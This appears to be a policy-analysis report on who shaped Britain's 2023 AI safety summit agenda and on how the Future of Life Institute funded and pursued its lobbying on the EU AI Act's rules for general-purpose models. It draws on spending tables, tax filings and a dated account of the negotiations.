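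The warnings also explain the government's urgency better than they explain its narrow agenda. Dunn reports that when Hinton met the Cabinet Office minister Alex Burghart, he was most concerned about persuasion. Hinton is said to have told Burghart that Donald Trump had sent a mob to the Capitol "just from tweeting", and that a superintelligence might get people to do far more. This warning was about politics and public opinion, yet ministers left misinformation out of the summit's main subjects. The American government heard the same scientists and drew wider conclusions. Quartz reported that during the summit, Vice-President Kamala Harris called for action on "the full spectrum" of AI risks.

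The donors' money also helped bring these warnings to the public. FLI organised the March letter, and the Center for AI Safety, which had received money from Open Philanthropy, organised the May statement. But Hinton had a long career and a senior job at Google, so his views on AI did not depend on grants.

### Sunak's legacy and Britain's place in the world

AI safety was a subject on which Britain could lead quickly without a large market or leading AI companies of its own, so it would have suited a prime minister who wanted prestige for himself and his country. Dunn argues that Britain had no important foundation models, since Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, so Sunak could only offer to bring other people together. The summit took place within five months of its announcement, at the site where British codebreakers had used some of the first computers.

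Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, saw the same motive. He wrote in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* that the effort that went into the summit suggested a prime minister "with one eye on his legacy". He added that a Britain outside the EU would want to show that it could offer a flexible alternative to European rules. These are inferences from Sunak's behaviour, not accounts from his advisers. Gill also doubted that voters would notice the summit, so any advantage Sunak was pursuing was probably not electoral.

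This explanation can also account for the narrow agenda. The OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7 were already working on bias, transparency and misinformation, and Britain would have been one participant among many. In the September introduction, ministers wrote that the summit should be "complementary and not duplicative" of such efforts. A civil servant with no interest in effective altruism could have chosen frontier safety simply because no other government had claimed it. But Sunak could have filled other gaps, such as the effect of AI on jobs, and ambition alone does not explain why he preferred frontier safety.

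Pressure for British leadership on AI also came from outside the circle of EA donors. In June 2023 the Tony Blair Institute urged the government to seek a leading global role in AI and to make its planned increase in computing power ten times larger. The institute's AI grant from Good Ventures came more than a year later. Dunn says most of the institute's money comes from the foundation of Larry Ellison, the American software billionaire.

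Ministers also saw safety as a way to promote the technology. On the eve of the summit, Donelan told a reception at Google DeepMind's headquarters that the biggest risk was "missing out on all these incredible opportunities". She said hospitals and transport companies would not adopt AI if the government scared people too much or failed to deal with the risks. Ministers had made much the same argument in March and April, which suggests that they added frontier risk to their growth policy rather than replacing it.

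### The AI companies

If the companies had been in control, we would expect ministers to have preferred voluntary promises to law, avoided issues that would immediately cost the companies money, and given way when the companies objected. Much of this happened. The companies agreed to tests that no law required them to accept. The declaration does not cover copyright, although artists and publishers were already suing AI developers. Sunak also met the head of Google's parent company two days after the Downing Street meeting, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023). Kak told Perrigo that there had been "complete industry capture" of the conversation about AI.

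The talks that followed the promise of access are the clearest evidence of the companies' power. According to TIME, officials first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, which would have let the government run and examine the models on its own computers. The companies refused to hand over their most valuable property. Officials soon accepted that they could do the tests they wanted through an ordinary chat interface, and privately admitted that the request had been a mistake. They also decided that staying on good terms with the companies mattered more than pressing them, because the Taskforce could do little without their cooperation.

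This shows that the companies could set the terms of testing, but not that they chose the subject of the summit. The government had already rejected new legislation in March, so the lack of a bill in November is weak evidence that anyone changed ministers' minds in May. Testing before release was also a real concession, and TIME says Britain was the first country to obtain one from these companies.

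The industry was also divided. A former official told Dunn that Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, complained that the focus on safety was "putting people off AI". Meta gives away many of its models, so rules based on the danger of powerful models would threaten its business more than OpenAI's. If companies did shape the agenda, the developers of closed models got what they wanted.

A comparison with Washington weakens the case further. The White House said that Altman, Amodei and Pichai also met senior American officials in May. The Biden administration nevertheless combined its concern about frontier models with measures on discrimination, privacy and work. The companies had access to both governments, so something else must explain why the British one chose a narrower focus. Advice to British ministers from other people may be the reason.

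### Advisers and think tanks

If the charge against EA-funded advisers is true, they should have arrived before the policy changed, the government should have adopted ideas distinctive to their network, and its papers should show how those ideas entered the policy.

The timing counts against the strongest version of the charge, because most of the people The Citizens profiled took up their roles after Sunak had announced the summit. Matt Clifford is an exception, as he was advising the prime minister on the Taskforce from April, according to a government announcement that Business Connect reproduced. But his background was in technology investment. De Zoete, the adviser with the largest part in Dunn's account, had worked on the Vote Leave campaign for Brexit and with Altman in Silicon Valley. Neither man's career supports the idea that effective altruists brought the subject into Downing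 Street.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank, sent ministers its views on the white paper in *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*. It welcomed their recognition that foundation models might need separate rules, but it also described "heightened concern around societal-scale risks" as having already developed since March. The submission therefore responded to the change in mood and cannot have started it. However, CLTR had been talking to officials for years and may have helped to put existential risk into earlier documents such as the white paper.

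The adviser explanation better fits the period from June to September, when the government turned a general promise to lead on safety into a detailed agenda. Hogarth later wrote that the department had only one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived in June. One of Dunn's sources complained that senior officials "outsourced technical understanding to universities and institutions". A government with so little expertise of its own depends heavily on outsiders who have proposals ready.

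Some of the summit's vocabulary came from such outsiders. In July 2023 Markus Anderljung of GovAI and colleagues published a paper on "frontier AI regulation", which proposed rules for models whose capabilities could threaten public safety. By September the government had renamed the Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce and made "frontier AI" the subject of the summit. The programme also included "responsible capability scaling", the idea that a company should test its models as they grow and strengthen its safeguards when they become more dangerous. Anthropic and ARC Evals (part of the organisation Christiano had co-founded) developed early versions of this idea.

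But both terms had support from companies as well as EA-funded groups. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft called their industry body the Frontier Model Forum. In the September introduction, officials acknowledged that their definition of frontier AI built on ones from "various civil society and corporate actors". The wording shows that the government borrowed from a community in which researchers at think tanks and AI companies worked closely together, but not which group was decisive.

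Campaigners with the strongest views about extinction got far less than they wanted. In *Taking control*, a paper addressed to the governments preparing for the summit, Miotti (2025) asked them to ban the training of any model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, roughly the scale of ChatGPT, except at a single international institution. Miotti, who worked for the campaign group Control AI and the AI company Conjecture, wrote that even an "adequate" summit would have to acknowledge the risk of extinction and agree in principle to limit the growth of AI models. The Bletchley Declaration did neither, so the summit was "insufficient" by this standard. Miotti also criticised responsible scaling because it left companies to decide how much risk to accept.

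This is good evidence against the claim that people worried about extinction dictated the result. It is weaker evidence against influence by GovAI and CLTR, whose proposals were more moderate and closer to what ministers did. Conjecture's own chief executive, Connor Leahy, told Perrigo that Britain had done "something really phenomenal".

The focus on misuse can also be explained without effective altruism. Security services had worried about biological weapons and cyber-attacks for decades, and three of the Taskforce's advisers were national security officials. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the summit's first day, described three camps there in his commentary for the Blavatnik School of Government. Besides the doomers, there were optimists such as Meta's representatives, who saw few dangers, and "securo-pragmatists" like Martin, who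 wanted to manage a series of separate threats. Martin thought doomers dominated some of the discussions but not all. Loss of control is the agenda item that most clearly reflects the concerns of the EA-funded groups, although Hinton, Bengio and the three executives shared them.

Internal papers could settle more of this than any comparison of public texts. The joint statement of 24 May contains only what both sides were happy to publish, whereas a civil servant's minutes might show who first mentioned a summit. Officials' advice to Sunak between the white paper and the June announcement would show what they thought he was trying to achieve. Departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, which can show whether GovAI, CLTR or an AI company saw a minister at the relevant time. But these lists give only a few words on each meeting's purpose, and do not normally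 cover the more junior officials who write the first drafts. People can request drafts and emails under the Freedom of Information Act, although departments can often withhold material about how they formed a policy.

TIME and Dunn rely on interviews for what people said in private, and Ritchie and colleagues rely on press reports. The most useful record would be the drafts of the September introduction, with the comments on them. If a researcher from an EA-funded group had proposed leaving bias and job losses to other forums, and ministers had accepted the change, critics would have strong evidence of influence on the agenda. If officials had already decided in June to leave those issues to other forums, to avoid competing with the G7, the charge would be much weaker.

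## Who paid for the Future of Life Institute's work in Brussels, and what did it ask for?

The charge against the British government depends largely on private conversations and unpublished drafts, but FLI lobbied in Brussels under its own name and published much of what it wanted from the AI Act. The dispute about FLI is over how much it spent, where the money came from and whether the donors decided how FLI used it.

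### The Brussels team

FLI started work in Brussels in May 2021, a month after the European Commission proposed the AI Act. It hired Mark Brakel, a Dutch diplomat who had served in Iraq, and Risto Uuk, a researcher who had worked on AI for the World Economic Forum and the Commission. In *AMA*, a January 2022 question-and-answer session on the EA Forum, Brakel and Uuk said they were the whole EU team and were looking for a third person.

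FLI's staff dealt mainly with the EU institutions on the AI Act. They also campaigned for a treaty on autonomous weapons, for which they approached national governments because the EU has little power over security. They had been in touch with Sweden, Estonia, Belgium, the Netherlands and France, among others. They thought their biggest obstacle was how few people worked on the issues FLI cared about, and they were glad that GovAI and CLTR were starting to do more.

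FLI also runs a website that explains the AI Act, and Uuk writes a newsletter about the law every two weeks. Both probably improved FLI's reputation a lot, because officials, journalists and company lawyers all needed to follow a text that kept changing. The website discloses who owns it. FLI's *About us* page says it "works closely with leading AI developers" when it prepares its policy positions. FLI takes no donations from these companies, but it evidently consulted them.

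### What it spent, and what the companies spent

FLI reported spending €446,619 on EU advocacy in 2024, including salaries and fees for the consultancy Dentons Global Advisors. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Lobbying Spend* (2026) quotes this statement from FLI's entry in the EU Transparency Register, the public list of lobbying organisations. The entry lists six lobbyists, equivalent to 3.25 full-time staff.

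FLI seems to have volunteered the figure, which it gave in a section for additional information. Organisations that register as non-commercial have not had to declare a lobbying budget since September 2021, according to LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024), a page on a site that republishes the register's data. FLI therefore did not have to publish a budget for most of the time the EU was negotiating the AI Act. It probably spent less then than in 2024, because its team was smaller.

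Companies do have to declare what they spend. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory in Brussels and LobbyControl in Germany, add up the declarations every few years. The table draws on *Big Tech dominates lobbying in Brussels*, a newspaper report of the two groups' 2021 study; Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (2023); The Next Web's *Tech companies spend €113M per year on lobbying EU policies* (2023); LobbyControl's *Lobby expenses and number of lobbyists top 20 companies*; and Kroet's *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (2025).

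| Annual EU lobbying | August 2021 | September 2023 | December 2023 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | €5.5m | €8m | €8m | €10m |
| Google | over €5m | €5.5m | €5.5m | not given |
| Microsoft | over €5m | €5m | €7m | €7m |
| Whole digital industry | €97m | €113m | not given | €151m |
| FLI | not given | not given | not given | €0.45m (for 2024) |

The dates are those of the studies, and the spending is usually from the year before. Companies declare their spending as a range, and in 2023 the campaigners used the bottom of that range, so the true sums may be higher. In the latest figures, Meta spent about 22 times as much as FLI, and Microsoft about 16 times. The whole industry spent nearly 340 times as much as FLI, but that total covers all digital laws, not only the AI Act.

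The gap in staff was much narrower. LobbyControl's table lists 17.1 lobbyists for Meta, 8.7 for Google and 5.8 for Microsoft, so FLI later had more than half as many people as Microsoft. FLI's lobbyists also worked on only a few subjects, whereas Microsoft's had to cover every EU law that affected the company.

Companies had far better access to the Commission's senior officials. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech takes EU lobby spending to an all time high* (2021) counted 270 of these officials' meetings since November 2019 and found that 75% were with industry. The group's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) put the share at 86% for meetings on AI in 2023. FLI shared the other 14% with trade unions, consumer groups, universities and everyone else. But these counts leave out meetings with Members of the European Parliament (MEPs), their advisers and national diplomats,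 who wrote many of the changes to the law.

The €446,619 that FLI declared is best read as the cost of its own EU team, and the full cost of the lobbying it paid for in Europe was higher. FLI also gave money to The Future Society, which had four part-time lobbyists in Brussels and seven recorded meetings with senior Commission officials, but declared no lobbying costs. In Germany, FLI declared that it spent nothing on lobbying in 2025, yet its entry in the country's lobby register lists three people who lobby for it and describes direct meetings with members of the Bundestag, the German parliament. The 2023 version of that entry notes that FLI had refused to give some of the information.

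### What it asked for

FLI mainly asked for the AI Act to cover general-purpose systems. Brakel and Uuk argued that this would also help people who worried mostly about discrimination. They quoted a paper on foundation models explaining that a flaw in such a model can cause harm in the products that other companies build on it. For example, if a model has learned to rate some groups of people lower than others, a recruitment firm and a bank that both use it may each treat those people unfairly. If the rules applied only to the recruiter and the bank, the company that made the model would have no duty to fix it. Bundestag's *EU-KI-Gesetz* (2024), another entry in the German register, shows that in June 2024 FLI still said it wanted the law to regulate general-purpose models.

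FLI also wanted a wider ban on manipulation. The Commission had proposed banning AI that manipulates people by "subliminal" methods, a word Brakel thought would create loopholes. In an article for the news site EURACTIV, FLI's team asked for a broader definition covering harm to society as well as physical and psychological harm to individuals. The Commission's version could have missed a system that pushed thousands of voters towards a false belief without injuring any of them.

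FLI sent the Commission comments on liability, the rules on who must pay when an AI system causes damage. It also backed a statement by European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, that dealt largely with bias, discrimination and fairness. By June 2025 the AI Act was law and FLI had moved on to the code of practice, which sets out how companies can meet their duties on general-purpose models. It told the Bundestag that the code should require qualified, independent outsiders to test the models.

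Few of these demands mention extinction, and many groups with no interest in it could have supported them. Brakel and Uuk said openly that many academics and policymakers in the EU gave little thought to the long-term effects of AI, but that the gap between the two sides was small in practice. A rule against manipulation or biased models has the same effect whatever its supporters fear most, though a critic might call these demands a way of getting extreme-risk policy adopted under another name.

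### POLITICO's profile

In a late 2022 profile, which the Armenian news site NEWS.am summarized, POLITICO described FLI as a lobby group backed by Elon Musk and linked to a controversial ideology popular with technology billionaires. It reported that FLI's three-person team had influenced some of the most disputed parts of the AI Act, and that Google and Microsoft had ended up on the losing side.

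The profile's best-placed source was Kai Zenner, digital policy adviser to Axel Voss, a centre-right German MEP who worked on the law. Zenner called FLI's staff "rather pragmatic" and credited them with legal and technical expertise. He thought they were "sometimes a bit too worried about technology" but raised many good points. He said nothing about their money. An adviser in a small parliamentary office has a practical reason to listen to people who understand both the law and the technology.

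Others told POLITICO that FLI was worried about unlikely threats and might distract from more urgent problems. POLITICO also thought the group's reputation could suffer from its ties to effective altruism and to Musk, who had just bought Twitter and was dismissing much of its staff. Politicians, it said, might be nervous about meeting a group he had funded.

Brakel answered the point about unlikely threats by citing plane crashes in which pilots could not overrule an autopilot, and the storming of the US Capitol, which he blamed on an algorithm designed to hold people's attention. He argued that these were already failures of AI safety and that more powerful systems could do more harm.

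POLITICO may have exaggerated how badly the companies had lost. Three months later, Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) concluded that the companies' lobbying had worked, because both the Parliament and the member governments had put off the question of general-purpose AI.

### Buterin's gift

FLI was a small organisation before 2021. In 2020 it spent $469,000 and paid no salaries, according to tax filings published by ProPublica, an American news organisation. Then Vitalik Buterin gave it cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million on paper.

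The creators of Shiba Inu, a "meme coin" that began more or less as a joke, gave Buterin half of the cryptocurrency's supply to promote it. The price then rose sharply until his holding was worth more than $1 billion. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* reports that he expected the bubble to burst quickly. He exchanged some of the coins for ether and gave the proceeds to several causes. He then gave half of the remaining coins to CryptoRelief, an Indian medical relief effort, and half to FLI.

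FLI raised about $500 million from its share, by Buterin's account. The paper value was higher because it assumes that every coin can be sold at the current price. A large seller may run out of buyers at that price and have to accept less and less for the remaining coins. Buterin had expected FLI to get far less than it did, because so few people were trading the coin.

FLI's tax filings fit this account. They record $670.5 million in contributions in 2021 and a $123.6 million loss on the sale of assets. If nearly all of that loss came from the Shiba Inu coins, the coins sold for about $542 million. The filings also show that the gift was made in 2021 and not in 2024, when FLI's entire revenue was $21.3 million.

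### Where the money went

Most of the money left FLI within two years. The table combines the tax filings with the audited 2025 accounts in FLI's *Financial Statements*.

| Year | Contributions received | Spending, including grants | Left at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.5m | $0.5m | $2.4m |
| 2021 | $670.5m | $16.1m | $537.1m |
| 2022 | $0.02m | $379.0m | $11.6m |
| 2023 | $4.9m | $16.3m | $1.2m |
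| 2024 | $21.1m | $17.4m | $5.1m |
| 2025 | $45.2m | $46.2m | $4.3m |

In 2022 FLI gave $372.7 million to other charitable organisations and lost $150.8 million on its investments, according to its *Statements of Financial Position*. The grants almost certainly included one of $162.6 million that set up a new body called the Lightcone Foundation, because American tax filings republished by Siviq show Lightcone's assets rising from nothing to $147.7 million that year. Kindora, a database of charities, dates the grant to 2025, but FLI's grants that year came to only $26.7 million.

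Lightcone gave FLI $45.2 million in 2025, 99% of FLI's revenue, and FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, sits on Lightcone's board. FLI told the German register that the money came without restrictions. On its website, FLI says that "funds functioning as an endowment" covered the gap between its income and its spending. FLI had only about $5 million of its own at the start of 2025, so these funds must be mainly Lightcone's. The money almost certainly came from Buterin, but a reader who saw only Lightcone's name in a lobby register would not learn that.

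The Brussels team's declared budget for 2024 was about $480,000, less than 3% of what FLI spent that year. The proceeds from the coins would pay for such a team for about a thousand years. FLI could have spent much more in Brussels. Its worldwide spending in 2025, about €39 million, was similar to the combined EU lobbying spending of Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* puts at more than €35 million. Apart from grants, most of FLI's money went on publicity, staff and outside contractors.

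### Did Buterin direct the lobbying?

In March 2026 Buterin wrote on X that his gift did not mean he agreed with FLI's current politics. He said FLI had won him over in 2021 with a plan to work on biological, nuclear and AI risks, peace and better public reasoning, but had since turned to cultural and political campaigning. By his account, FLI told him that the situation had changed because artificial general intelligence was approaching, and that somebody had to counter the large AI companies' lobbying money.

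This did not persuade Buterin, who feared that big, well-funded political campaigns could produce results that were "both authoritarian and fragile". Governments might ban AI models that anyone can download and modify, or choose one approved company to develop the technology. He also thought rules that make models refuse dangerous requests would be easy to get around. He would rather fund defensive technology, and had recently committed about $40 million for secure hardware and systems.

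Buterin's statement makes it hard to believe that he was directing FLI's campaigns in 2026, since he was complaining about them in public. It also fits FLI's account of an unconditional gift from a donor with no say in its decisions. The statement is weaker evidence about his role in FLI's work on the AI Act, because the law was nearly two years old by then and his complaint was about what FLI had become since 2021. He did not say whether he had known about the Brussels team or approved of its work at the time. He had also chosen FLI after seeing its plans, so he knew he was paying for work on AI risk.

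Buterin's gift nevertheless gave FLI a lasting presence in Brussels. FLI's whole budget in 2020 was about the same as the declared cost of its EU team in 2024. It had $2.4 million in reserve, enough to pay Brakel and Uuk for several years, so it could have opened the office without his money but could hardly have kept it going alongside a worldwide campaign and a large grant programme. There is no evidence that Buterin told FLI what to ask for.

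### Musk, Tallinn and effective altruism

Musk gave early and comparatively little. Soon after FLI was founded in 2014, he paid for its first grant programme for AI safety research. FLI received $13.5 million in contributions from all donors between 2014 and 2020, about 2% of what it received in 2021. By the time POLITICO called FLI a Musk-backed group, Buterin had given it many times more than Musk could have. FLI now says it would refuse money from Musk's company SpaceXAI, as from any other AI developer.

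Tallinn's influence comes from his seat on FLI's board more than from his donations. He has been on the board since the beginning, and the tax filings show no pay for him. An earlier version of FLI's finances page stated that donors do not influence its positions, "with the exception of Jaan Tallinn". The current version adds that he is subject to the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors. His investment in Anthropic is a more serious concern than his donations, because FLI was lobbying for rules that would apply to Anthropic.

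In 2015 Open Philanthropy gave FLI $1,186,000 to fund more research proposals. It gave another $100,000 in 2016 but noted reservations about FLI's plans.

The Brussels staff were closer to effective altruism than FLI's denial of any affiliation suggests. They looked for a colleague on the EA Forum, and Uuk had done research for the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Brakel told POLITICO that he chose AI policy because he could be effective there and few others were working on it. Effective altruists choose causes in much the same way, but many other people choose careers this way too.

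FLI also described its work differently to different readers. On the EA Forum, Brakel and Uuk wrote that FLI's first priority in Europe was to "mitigate the (existential) risk of increasingly powerful artificial intelligence". On the AI Act website, which officials and companies were more likely to read, the first priority was to "promote the beneficial development of artificial intelligence". Both listed regulating autonomous weapons second. Lobbyists often adapt their language to their audience, and the forum post was public and easy for officials to find. But the AI Act website page mentions only "large-scale, extreme risks", so anyone who knew FLI only from that website would have had to look more closely to see how much extinction mattered to it.

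## Did the Future of Life Institute change what the AI Act says about foundation models?

FLI published its demands and the EU institutions published their main drafts, so anyone can compare the two at each stage. The final AI Act meets FLI's central demand by putting duties on companies that develop general-purpose models as well as on those that use them. But negotiators rejected several of FLI's more specific proposals, and people with very different fears about AI had also wanted developers to have duties.

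### The gap in the Commission's draft

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by what people would use them for. A program that screened job applicants was high-risk and had to meet strict requirements, while a spam filter had to meet almost none. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) traces this approach to a Commission white paper from February 2020. The approach depended on each system having an "intended purpose". GPT-3, which OpenAI released in June 2020, had none, because customers could build anything from a chatbot to an advertising tool on it.

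The Commission at first thought a definition of general-purpose systems unnecessary "as only high-risk use is regulated", according to minutes of Council meetings, where member governments negotiate EU laws. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained the minutes. The Mozilla Foundation, which campaigns for an open internet, later complained that the draft "effectively exempted" the developers of general-purpose models from several requirements.

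The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its objections in *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) on 4 August, almost 16 months before ChatGPT was released. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, recalls that FLI "and other stakeholders" used that summer's public consultation to warn that the draft had no way to deal with general-purpose AI.

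In November 2021 Slovenia, which held the Council's rotating presidency, added an article on general-purpose systems to the draft. Uuk calls this the first sign that a law organised around uses had a gap. The article came less than four months after FLI's paper, which is the best evidence from timing that FLI had an early effect. But neither Uuk nor Corporate Europe Observatory explains why Slovenian officials added it, and the timing fits the others who had raised the problem in the consultation equally well.

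### FLI's proposed articles and the Council's answer

In spring 2022 FLI turned its warning into legal text. The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022), from March, and the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), from May, proposed the same new articles. Developers of general-purpose systems would have to:

- meet the high-risk requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in full, and the other high-risk requirements as far as possible
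- assess foreseeable misuse and check regularly for new risks
- give customers instructions and safety information
- register their systems in an EU database
- have an approved outside body assess each system before they sold it

A company that adapted a model for a high-risk use would take on a provider's duties as well.

FLI credited an early version of the definition to Axel Voss, the German MEP, and much of its economic argument to ALLAI, an organisation that works on responsible AI. ALLAI had argued that if the law exempted developers, the whole burden would fall on their customers. Many of these were small firms that could not inspect the models they used, and some might find it impossible to comply.

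FLI attributed the proposal to Voss, but it is unclear whether the MEP's office thought of it first or FLI helped to inspire it. Kai Zenner, who praised FLI's staff to POLITICO, was Voss's adviser, and lobbyists have good reason to present a demand as something a member of parliament already supports.

France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and proposed requirements for general-purpose systems. These were lighter than the rules for high-risk systems, and developers would check their own compliance, whereas FLI wanted an outside body to do it. Minutes from 17 May show that some governments welcomed the French proposal and others wanted to leave general-purpose AI out of the law altogether. By then the Commission had changed its mind and supported including it.

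Google objected to the French text, telling the Commission that it "completely shifts the burden" to developers. In July it said developers would find some requirements "difficult or impossible to meet in practice". Microsoft wrote to the Czech government, which held the next presidency, that the law needed no section on general-purpose AI. In September the American government made much the same case in an informal paper. BSA, a trade association that Microsoft had created, collected signatures for a letter against the proposals. Sebastiano Toffaletti, who ran the European Digital SME Alliance, said large technology companies had asked some of its members to sign. The alliance advised them not to, because an exemption for developers would leave small firms with the work of complying.

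In December 2022, the member governments agreed a position under which some high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems, but the Commission would decide how to adapt them after a consultation and a study of the likely effects. Corporate Europe Observatory calculated that this would take at least 18 months. FLI had won the principle that developers should have duties, but had no guarantee of what those duties would be. *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) later urged negotiators to put the rules in the law itself.

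### ChatGPT and Parliament's position

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a week before the Council finished its text. The source for this timing is Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, a critical blog post that summarises a newspaper interview with Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the law at the Commission. Governments had already been arguing about general-purpose AI for a year, so ChatGPT cannot explain how the subject got into the negotiations.

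Mazzini nevertheless attributes the chapter mainly to ChatGPT. "Without ChatGPT, the chapter on general-purpose AI models (GPAI) would never have existed," he said in TVBS News' *AI rules too ambiguous, says architect of EU’s AI Act*. Others had proposed such rules before ChatGPT, so his claim is much more plausible if it refers only to the detailed chapter that became law. The Council had postponed the details, and early in 2023 Parliament's negotiators were still setting the subject aside for separate discussion. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) also describes legislators as surprised by the popularity of ChatGPT and similar systems.

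MEPs had disagreed about general-purpose AI well before ChatGPT. In amendments from 2022, the Greens and the Left wanted to treat any system with an undetermined use as high-risk. The liberal Renew group wanted developers to meet only the requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, the same ones FLI wanted them to meet in full. The centre-right European People's Party would have added checks on risk management, data and transparency. The conservative ECR group wanted the law to exclude general-purpose systems unless someone put them to a regulated use. FLI's proposals were therefore tougher than Renew's but within the range of what MEPs were already considering.

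In March 2023 the two MEPs leading the work, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed treating systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Voss objected that this would cover many harmless activities. Parliament adopted a narrower approach in June. The 2024 white paper *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* notes that Parliament's version was the only draft with detailed rules on foundation models.

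Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) describes the main duties. Developers would have to show regulators the "reasonably foreseeable" risks of a foundation model to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. If the model generated content, they would also have to make clear that a machine had produced it and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

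FLI had asked for developers to assess "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but the similarity is weak evidence of influence, because FLI itself had pointed out that product-safety laws commonly use such language. Parliament's concern for the environment and copyright did not come from FLI's proposed articles, which mention neither.

Brakel and Uuk welcomed the new duties in July but disliked the separate category of foundation models. They calculated that Anthropic's Claude would escape it, because at the time Anthropic offered Claude only as a finished product and other companies could not build on it. Developers might then keep their models away from European customers to avoid the rules. FLI preferred the Council's approach, which treated all general-purpose systems alike. It also asked for three additions:

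- Developers would check who their customers were and how they used the model.
- Outside bodies would assess models, as FLI had wanted in 2022.
- A new EU agency, the AI Office, would coordinate enforcement.

Parliament had already proposed an AI Office, so FLI was supporting an existing idea.

FLI may have had more effect through its public campaign than through these papers. While MEPs were drafting their position, it published its letter calling for a six-month pause. According to Silicon Continent's summary of Mazzini's account, ChatGPT's sudden arrival created "enormous time pressure" and encouraged "apocalyptic scenarios". The post cites as examples FLI's letter and a speech that September in which Commission President Ursula von der Leyen warned about extinction. TVBS News also connects the letter with the later decision to put "systemic risk" in the law.

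Benifei described Parliament's motives very differently. "Reality is about what happens today, not apocalyptic scenarios," he said in *EU’s new A.I. regulation looks past ‘existential risks’* (Vanham and Gordon, 2023). He had good reason to present his law as practical, but the list of harms in Parliament's text supports him. The letter probably made legislators feel more pressure to act, but its subject, the danger of ever more powerful models, is harder to find in what Parliament adopted that June.

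### The AI Now brief

The strongest evidence that the EU could have regulated developers without FLI is a brief on general-purpose AI and the AI Act, published in April 2023 by a group that distrusted FLI's wider aims. The group was led by Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, and Alex Hanna and Timnit Gebru of the Distributed AI Research Institute. Gebru, who lost her job co-leading Google's AI ethics team after writing a paper on the harms of large language models, is a prominent critic of arguments about existential risk. Mozilla, whose researcher Maximilian Gahntz co-wrote the brief, counted 57 individuals and institutions that signed in support.

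They argued that the law should cover a model from its development onwards, because customers cannot undo a developer's choices about data and design. They also objected to letting developers escape responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer. The Council's draft could have allowed this, because it exempted developers who told customers not to use a system for high-risk purposes. FLI made the same objection in July.

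On these points the two groups wanted almost the same law, but they differed more on testing. The AI Now brief warned regulators not to approve narrow evaluation methods that could become a "superficial checkbox exercise", and called for wide consultation first. FLI put more trust in formal assessment, provided an outsider carried it out.

AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit that investigates automated decisions, demanded regulation of general-purpose AI but refused to support FLI's pause letter. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said "horror scenarios" distracted people from harms that needed immediate attention, and the group blamed longtermism for these scenarios. AlgorithmWatch also had its own access to MEPs, having recorded nine meetings with them on AI by January 2023.

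The Slovenian and French drafts came before these groups' 2023 statements, so the statements cannot explain them. But the statements do show that by the time Parliament wrote its rules, an MEP who dismissed the risk of extinction from AI could still have wanted to regulate foundation models.

### Who met the officials

Corporate Europe Observatory also counted meetings on AI in Parliament, where companies again had the most access. Its totals cover different periods:

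| Meetings on AI | Total | With industry and trade associations | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEPs, to mid-January 2023 | 1,012 | 56% | Google had 28, the most of any lobbyist |
| MEPs, 2023 to 12 October | 277 | 185 (67%) | About one in ten was with civil society |
| Senior Commission officials, 2023 to the autumn | 97 | 84 (87%) | 12 were with civil society and 1 with researchers |

A later Corporate Europe Observatory article (2024) put the industry's share of Commission meetings for all of 2023 at 78%. FLI was not among the ten lobbyists with the most MEP meetings up to January 2023. That list includes the consumer organisation BEUC, with 18 meetings, and European Digital Rights, with 11, so even among non-profits FLI was not one of the most frequent visitors to MEPs.

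The figures for Parliament leave out many meetings. Only the MEPs in charge of a law have to declare theirs, and their assistants don't have to declare any. One assistant told Corporate Europe Observatory that good lobbyists prefer to see assistants because assistants do the drafting. FLI's best-known contact in Parliament was an adviser, so the count could easily miss its most useful conversations, and it could miss the companies' conversations too. Diplomats who negotiate in the Council don't have to declare any lobby meetings.

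The companies also had the staff to work through the whole law line by line. FLI drafted a few articles, while Meta sent member governments a 134-page document that set out the three institutions' texts in columns and added a fourth column, "Meta's suggestion", with new wording for dozens of articles. In October 2023 negotiators considered a top category of "very capable foundation models" whose developers would face outside audits. On 13 October, four days before the press reported the plan, Microsoft sent governments a paper supporting rules for "only the most capable category". Google wanted negotiators to reject the category.

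### France, Germany and Italy against binding rules

The negotiations nearly collapsed on 10 November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and Parliament's negotiators walked out. Later that month the three governments proposed codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. Their position would have defeated FLI's central demand.

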